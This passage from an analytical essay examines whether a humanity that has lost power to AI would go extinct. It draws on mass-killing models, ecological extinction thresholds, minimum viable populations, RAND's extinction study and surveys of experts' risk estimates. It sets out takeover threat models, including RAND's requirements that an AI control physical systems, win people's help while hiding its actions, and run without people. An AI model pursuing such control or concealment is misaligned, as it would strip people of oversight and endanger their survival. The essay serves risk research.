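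Suppose the ruling group has 60 members, the minority has 40, and everyone pays 0.2 units in tax. Splitting the revenue equally per person would give the minority 40 per cent. Let λ be the fraction of that share that the rulers must pay the minority. If λ = 0.5, the minority receives 20 per cent of revenue.

| Oil revenue | λ | What the rulers keep if the minority lives | What they keep if it is gone |
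|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 20 | 17 |
| 15 | 0.5 | 28 | 27 |
| 15 | 0.8 | 23.8 | 27 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 96 | 112 |

The rulers gain by killing the minority only when its share of the oil is worth more than the taxes it pays, which happens when oil revenue is large. The second and third rows show the paper's result that pressure to treat the minority more fairly can turn killing from a loss into a gain, because the rulers' only gain from killing is keeping what they would otherwise owe the minority.

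Esteban and colleagues don't discuss AI, but people who lived on dividends or a basic income would, like this minority, have a claim on a large income that they did little to produce. As with the seizure of property, a larger claim would give others a stronger motive to get rid of them, though they might also have more power to defend it. The model also makes shared institutions look more dangerous than Assadi does, because in it a common budget gives one side a reason to get rid of the other.

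The record is broadly consistent with this. The 2010 version of the paper counts mass killings in 50 of 152 civil wars between 1960 and 2000, but in none of 23 wars between states, where the two sides have no budget to share. Countries with more oil relative to their economies had more mass killing. The results also weaken Rummel's claim. Earlier studies had linked autocracy to mass killing, but the link usually stopped being statistically significant once the researchers controlled for killing in the previous year and for other differences between countries.

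In data on ethnic minorities from 1996 to 2000, those with more oil and gas under their land were more likely to suffer massacres, and so were larger minorities. If being a small share of the population were the main danger, the smallest groups should have been the most frequent victims. But the data contain only 657 observations, and massacres are rare, so one or two conflicts could strongly influence the result.

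Research is mixed on whether excluding a group from political power raises its risk of mass killing. Uzonyi and Asal (2019) find that ethnic discrimination influenced genocide between 1955 and 2005 but not politicide, the killing of people for their political affiliation. They argue that genocide is meant to remove an outsider group, while politicide is meant to remove a violent threat to the rulers. Exclusion may also raise the risk indirectly. Wimmer, Cederman and Min find that rebellion is more common where the state shuts more of its population out of power, and most mass killing happens during or soon after internal conflict. But *Ethnic dominance and exclusion* (2022) warns that researchers often use measures of exclusion without enough scrutiny.

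Low power alone therefore predicts little. In *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?*, Harff examines 126 internal wars and collapses of government that began between 1955 and 1997, and finds that 35 led to genocide or politicide. Other studies she cites show that such killing often follows an abrupt change in who holds power. She also found that regimes based on an ethnic minority were especially likely to attack the majority. The Early Warning Project's *Methodology* lists 38 variables it uses to forecast mass killing. As in the bargaining models, the danger seems to depend on threats and sudden shifts in power as well as on how much power the victims have.

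### How many species survive in a smaller area

Ecologists have a formula that looks much more like a risk curve. The species–area relation is

S = cA^z,

where S is the number of species in an area of size A, c depends on the region and the kind of organism, and z is often about 0.25. If habitat shrinks to a fraction s of its former area, the relation predicts that a fraction s^z of the species will eventually remain. With 90 per cent of the habitat gone, that is 0.1^0.25, or about 56 per cent.

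| Habitat left | Species left (z = 0.25) |
|---|---|
| 90% | 97% |
| 50% | 84% |
| 10% | 56% |
| 1% | 32% |
| 0.1% | 18% |

The curve has no threshold, but it gets steeper as habitat disappears. Losing the first tenth removes about 3 per cent of species, while losing the last tenth removes the remaining 56 per cent.

Stuart Pimm and Robert Askins tested the species-area relation in *Forest losses predict bird extinctions in eastern North America* (1995). Settlers had cleared about half of the region's forest, but only a few of its roughly 160 forest bird species had died out. Most of the 160 also lived elsewhere. Only about 28 lived mainly in the region, and the relation predicts the loss of 16 per cent of these, or four to five species. Four died out, including the passenger pigeon, which hunters killed in enormous numbers, so the close match is partly luck.

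Fangliang He and Stephen Hubbell argue in a 2011 paper that this method always overestimates extinctions from habitat loss. Ecologists draw the species-area curve by recording how much area they must search to find the first member of each species. A species dies out only when its last member loses its habitat, which usually requires destroying a much larger area.

The 44 per cent figure is the share of species expected to disappear when 90 per cent of their land is lost, not the chance that people would go extinct after the same loss. The first species to disappear are often those that live in one small place, but people live on every continent, so destroying one region would not kill them all. People can also hold property, bargain and invent ways to grow more food on each hectare, which other species cannot do.

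### Habitat thresholds

A single species can have a true extinction threshold. Russell Lande showed this in a model that he applied in 1988 to the northern spotted owl, which nests in the old forests of the American north-west. Young owls have to find an empty territory with suitable forest before they die. When little forest remains, too few of them succeed to replace the adults. The fraction of suitable territories that owls occupy in the long run is

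p = 1 − (1 − k)/h,

where h is the fraction of the landscape that is suitable and k is the fraction that owls would occupy if all of it were. Lande estimated k at about 0.79.

| Landscape with suitable forest | Suitable territories with owls |
|---|---|
| 100% | 79% |
| 38% | 45% |
| 25% | 16% |
| 21% or less | 0 |

The owls die out while a fifth of the landscape is still suitable. In this case, extinction does follow when the suitable share falls below a threshold, but the threshold depends on how well the owls breed, survive and search. A species with a k of 0.95 would last until only 5 per cent of the landscape was suitable. If each species has its own threshold, the total number of species can decline smoothly, as the species–area relation predicts.

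Field evidence for a common threshold of habitat loss is mixed. Henrik Andrén's 1994 review of birds and mammals found that once suitable habitat fell below 10 to 30 per cent of a landscape, the small size and isolation of the remaining patches began to do further harm. Trisha Swift and Susan Hannon's 2010 review of later work found thresholds for some species, but the levels varied by species and landscape. Neither review supports applying a figure like 20 per cent to people.

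But people could face a problem like the owl's. If small communities survived on scattered pieces of land and could no longer exchange food, medicine or marriage partners, each might have enough resources in an ordinary year but be unable to recover from a drought or an epidemic. People would then need a larger share than their total food requirements suggest, and the size of that share would depend on whether they could still travel and trade.

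### Delayed extinction

Species can survive for a long time after losing too much habitat. In *Habitat destruction and the extinction debt* (1994), David Tilman and colleagues called the extinctions still to come an extinction debt. Thomas Brooks, Stuart Pimm and Joseph Oyugi estimated in 1999 that forest fragments of about 1,000 hectares in Kenya take roughly 50 years to lose half of the bird species they will eventually lose. If the rate of loss stays proportional to the number of extinctions still to come, about a quarter of them will remain after a century.

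Wild mammals account for only about 4 per cent of the total mass of mammals, and people and their livestock account for the rest, according to a 2018 estimate by Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo. Yet only about 80 of some 6,500 mammal species have died out since 1500. This suggests that a group can fall to a very small share without losing most of its species, but the count leaves out earlier extinctions and surviving species that may already be bound to die out. North America lost about seven in ten genera of large mammals near the end of the last ice age, probably through a mixture of hunting and climate change. Losses were heaviest among large animals that breed slowly, as people do.

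An extinction debt is not always final, because habitat can grow back before the last animals die. People who noticed their own decline could also respond deliberately, if they still had enough land and freedom. But if a small human population survived with a low share of power for 50 years, that would be only weak evidence that it could survive that way for a thousand.

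## Physical routes to extinction and expert estimates

A powerless humanity dies out only if something kills everyone, wherever they live. In 2025, researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, studied whether AI could do this. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American).

### RAND's search for a conclusive threat

Vermeer's team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They thought people were too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed for AI to kill them all. They then tried to disprove this hypothesis. They counted only the death of the whole species as extinction, and they asked whether an AI could cause it, not whether it would try.

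The team examined nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They concluded that nuclear war would probably leave enough survivors to rebuild the species, but could not rule out extinction through pandemics or climate change. Vermeer writes that each route would be immensely challenging for an AI and that none of the team's scenarios could happen by accident.

According to the team, an AI would need four things to succeed. The table lists them and compares a world that people still run with one where they have lost nearly all power.

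| What an AI would need | If people still run the world | If people have lost nearly all power |
|---|---|---|
| The goal of causing extinction | Needed | Needed for a deliberate attempt, but not for extinction through neglect |
| Control of the physical systems that create the threat | It has to take this from people | It already has this |
| The ability to win people's help and hide its actions | Essential, because people could stop it | Much less important |
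| The ability to carry on without people | Far off today | Likely, though AI could take power before it has this ability |

RAND's conclusion is therefore most reassuring about the near future. If people handed over power grids, factories and armies to an AI, they would meet the second requirement for it and make the third much easier to meet.

### Adapting without land or power

People's ability to adapt also depends on what they control. A village can isolate itself during an epidemic only if it has its own food and water. Families can move to a milder climate only if they can travel and someone lets them settle there. Vermeer recommends better pandemic surveillance and limits on dangerous weapons and chemicals, but both require working governments.

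People could also stop being spread across the world. If they lived in a few large shelters of the kind Greenblatt imagines, they would all depend on the same few machines for air and heat, and a fault that would kill one town today could kill a large part of humanity.

Sienicki and Sienicki divide a catastrophe into steps, each of which needs its own argument. In two of these steps, people fail to stop the disaster and then fail to survive or recover. Suppose, with invented figures, that people fail to stop a spreading disaster in 20 per cent of cases and that nobody survives in 1 per cent of those. The disaster then causes extinction in 0.2 per cent of cases. If people could never stop it and the chance that nobody survives rose to 10 per cent, it would cause extinction in 10 per cent of cases, 50 times as often.

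A loss of power could therefore multiply the danger from disasters that people survive today. But deliberate attempts to kill everyone might become rarer, since powerless people pose no threat. RAND's study doesn't help settle which effect is larger, because it leaves aside whether an AI would make such an attempt. It also doesn't cover the industrial ruin of land, air and water that Critch describes. Living far apart would protect people much less from that than from a local disaster.

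### How many survivors would be enough

Vermeer writes that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. Even mass death on an almost unimaginable scale would leave far more survivors than that.

| Share of people who die | Survivors, out of 8.2 billion |
|---|---|
| 90% | 820 million |
| 99% | 82 million |
| 99.99% | 820,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 |
| 99.99999% | 820 |

A minimum viable population is the smallest population that has a good chance, such as 99 per cent, of lasting for a set time. Lochran Traill, Corey Bradshaw and Barry Brook collected published estimates for 212 species in 2007 and found a median of about 4,200 individuals. Curtis Flather and colleagues objected in 2011 that the estimates vary too much, even within a species, for any single number to be a useful rule.

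A smaller group might last for a while. In 1980 the geneticist Ian Franklin proposed that a population needs about 50 breeding adults to avoid severe inbreeding in the short term and about 500 to keep enough genetic variety in the long term. These figures are for an idealised population in which everyone has a similar chance of having children, so a real population usually has to be several times larger.

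Our ancestors may once have come close to these limits. In 2023, Wangjie Hu and colleagues estimated from modern DNA that our ancestors numbered only about 1,280 breeding individuals for more than 100,000 years, starting around 930,000 years ago. Other geneticists dispute this. Those ancestors also knew how to live off the land, which most people today do not.

The number of survivors matters less if they can't reach each other. If one person in 10,000 survived at random, a town of 50,000 would have five survivors. They would need to be free to travel and find others before they could form a lasting community.

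Suppose instead that 100 small communities survive, each with a 1 per cent chance of dying out every year, and that nobody can resettle an empty site. The chance that all 100 have died out is under 1 per cent after 300 years, but 52 per cent after 500 and over 99 per cent after 1,000. If each community founded a new one every 50 years on average, and empty land was plentiful, the number of communities would tend to grow. Recovery would then depend on access to land rather than on how many people survived the disaster.

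### What surveys of AI researchers ask

No one can test these possibilities directly, so much of the public debate relies on expert estimates. The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked a random 1,321 of them how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent.

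Other randomly chosen groups saw slightly different questions. The median was again 5 per cent when the question covered only the next 100 years, but 10 per cent when it covered only outcomes caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. Loss of control is just one way AI could cause such an outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together, and the higher median apparently came from the change in wording.

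AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024, and AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* announces the results. The Czech technology site SMARTmania, in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, gives a median of 10 per cent and a mean of 18 per cent among 1,489 answers to the question about extinction or severe disempowerment. A quarter of the answers were 1 per cent or lower and a quarter were 25 per cent or higher, according to the figures that Hanania cites in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

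Opinions may have changed since then. More than half of the researchers in a newer survey favour slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI, as Sandle reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026).

### Two outcomes in one answer

Two researchers could both put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10 per cent in a survey and still disagree widely about the risk curve at low human shares. Suppose one gives extinction 1 per cent and permanent disempowerment with survivors 9 per cent, while the other reverses these numbers. If people always lose power before they die out, the first researcher thinks a disempowered humanity has a 10 per cent chance of extinction, and the second thinks it has a 90 per cent chance.

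Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, acknowledges this problem in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The team wanted to cover every outcome that effectively ends humanity, so it isn't clear how much of the probability is for literal extinction. Grace sees some evidence that this share is low, because some respondents wrote about other outcomes and AI researchers often seem more worried about those.

Other studies have reused this wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard University with an adapted version. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) used the original to survey 241 language models from 33 developers. Models learn from human writing, so their answers are not independent evidence.

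A poll of AI safety leaders also combined human extinction with permanent disempowerment. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees for the probability that either would happen before 2100. The median was 25 per cent among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers publicly. One put extinction below 10 per cent but thought permanent disempowerment quite likely. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if people as they exist today were gone.

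News reports blur the outcomes further. In September 2026, Chivers wrote in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) about Christiano, whose quoted words concerned a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, was more specific that month. He put the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade above 10 per cent, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026)

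### Estimates for extinction alone

Ezra Karger and colleagues asked about extinction separately in a 2022 forecasting tournament. They counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained, which is close to the median minimum viable population. The median probability given to AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 0.38 per cent among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, and 3 per cent among AI experts.

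Tournament participants also estimated the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The median estimates were about 2 per cent among superforecasters and 12 per cent among AI experts. Both groups therefore thought mass death roughly four to six times as likely as extinction.

| Survey | Who answered | Outcome | Median | Selection effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
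| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 5% | 15% of those contacted took part |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,489 AI researchers | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 10% | About a tenth of those contacted took part |
| Safety summit, 2026 | 59 leaders in AI safety | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% | Most already worked on such risks, and all agreed to publication |
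| Harvard event, 2026 | Audience members, before the event | Extinction or severe disempowerment | In the 40–60% band | They chose to attend an event about the risk |
| Karger and colleagues, 2022 | 88 superforecasters | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | Chosen for their forecasting record, not for knowledge of AI |
| Karger and colleagues, 2022 | AI experts, from a group of 59 that also covered nuclear and biological risks | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | Many had links to effective altruism, a movement concerned about AI risk |

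The medians range from 0.38 to about 50 per cent, and much of the difference probably comes from who answered. People who think AI is harmless rarely work in AI safety or attend talks about extinction. This selection bias seems smaller in the AI Impacts surveys, because the 2023 invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress. Respondents in 2023 who had thought little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5 per cent.

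Surveys of researchers are also limited because expertise in building AI doesn't make someone good at predicting its effects on society. Superforecasters have done well on questions about the next few years, but nobody has a track record of predicting extinction.

People are also bad at stating very small probabilities. Karger and colleagues gave one group examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for odds in the form "1 in X". This group's answers about extinction were nearly a million times lower than answers given under the usual wording. Grace doubts that this undermines the AI Impacts results, because only one study has found the effect and someone who means 0.0001 per cent would more naturally enter 0 or 1 than 5. Even so, the difference between a median of 3 per cent and one of 0.38 per cent is hard to trust.

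### Priors from past events

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff looks for past events that resemble the arrival of AGI far more capable than people, instead of asking experts. Forecasters call such a group of events a reference class. The share of these events that led to disaster gives a prior, a starting estimate to adjust in light of other evidence.

This 2023 analysis gives separate priors for extinction and for AI control of resources. Its estimates of the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how the classes are combined, with averages of about 0.03 to 4 per cent. Its estimates of the share of humanity's current resources that AI would control range from 5 to 60 per cent, with averages of about 16 to 26 per cent. The table shows weighted averages over 50 years for some of the classes.

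| Reference class | Extinction | AI control of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more capable species | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| Known threats to humanity, such as asteroids | 0.005% | No estimate |
| Earlier major or threatening inventions | 3.9% | 13.7% |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 30.5% |
| Governments and corporations | No estimate | 20% |

The figure for earlier inventions depends heavily on which ones count as threatening. No invention has yet caused human extinction, so a simple frequency would be zero. Freitas-Groff instead starts from a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, which gives a probability of 0.5/(n + 1) after n threatening inventions and no extinctions. Someone who counts seven threatening inventions gets about 6 per cent, while someone who counts 81 gets 0.6 per cent.

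The method of averaging affects the result even more. The share of resources that a newly capable species takes over has a weighted arithmetic mean of 6.0 per cent but a weighted geometric mean of 0.014 per cent, because the geometric mean gives more influence to very small values. Freitas-Groff calls the work rough and urges readers to adjust the priors.

The two averages cover different events, since only the control figure counts governments and only the extinction figure counts asteroids. They therefore can't be combined to show that AI control of a fifth of all resources goes with an extinction risk of at most a few per cent. Control also includes resources that AI manages as people wish, so people may not have lost any effective power. The analysis gives some reason to expect AI to gain a large share of resources more often than it causes extinction, but it doesn't show how one affects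 the other.

### A question about the human share

None of these surveys specifies how much power people hold. Greenblatt's guess of a 25 per cent chance of extinction after an AI takeover comes closer, but it gives the risk at only one level of human power.

Forecasters already answer related conditional questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts gave about a 25 per cent chance that two more of the eight largest democracies would slide into authoritarianism by 2040 if AI progress was rapid. The institute has also asked about an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10 per cent of people, according to Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article. That threshold would include a disaster that more than 7 billion people survived.

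A usable question about the human share might read:

> Suppose people are alive on 1 January 2060 and can effectively control between 1 and 10 per cent of the world's electricity supply. "Effectively control" means they could switch that share off or redirect it within a week, even if AI systems objected. What is the probability that no human is alive on 1 January 2160?

The same question could use farmland or armed forces as the measure instead of electricity. Respondents would also answer the question for other ranges and estimate how likely each range is. One respondent might answer as follows.

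| Share that people control in 2060 | Chance of this share | Chance of extinction by 2160, given this share |
|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | 60% | 1% |
| 10–50% | 15% | 1% |
| 1–10% | 10% | 2% |
| 0.1–1% | 5% | 20% |
| Below 0.1% | 10% | 22% |

This respondent believes in a threshold at a share of around 1 per cent. Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives an overall extinction risk of about 4 per cent. Someone who wrote 4 per cent in every row would get the same overall risk without believing in any threshold, and the two would give the same answer in an ordinary survey.

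The survey should also ask for separate answers for cases where AI systems seized power and cases where people gave it away. It could ask how the risk would change if a treaty kept the human share above 10 per cent in an otherwise identical world, to test whether a larger share would itself protect people. A final question could ask for the chance that fewer than 5,000 people remain, since such a group might not die out until after 2160.

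The answers would be difficult to score, because nobody would be left to check them if extinction happened, and if it didn't, most of the forecasters would have died long before the result was known. Organisers could instead score shorter-term predictions, such as the fraction of power stations that people can still shut down by hand in 2030. That would help identify people who can predict how much control humanity will keep, though they might be no better than others at predicting whether people would survive without that control.
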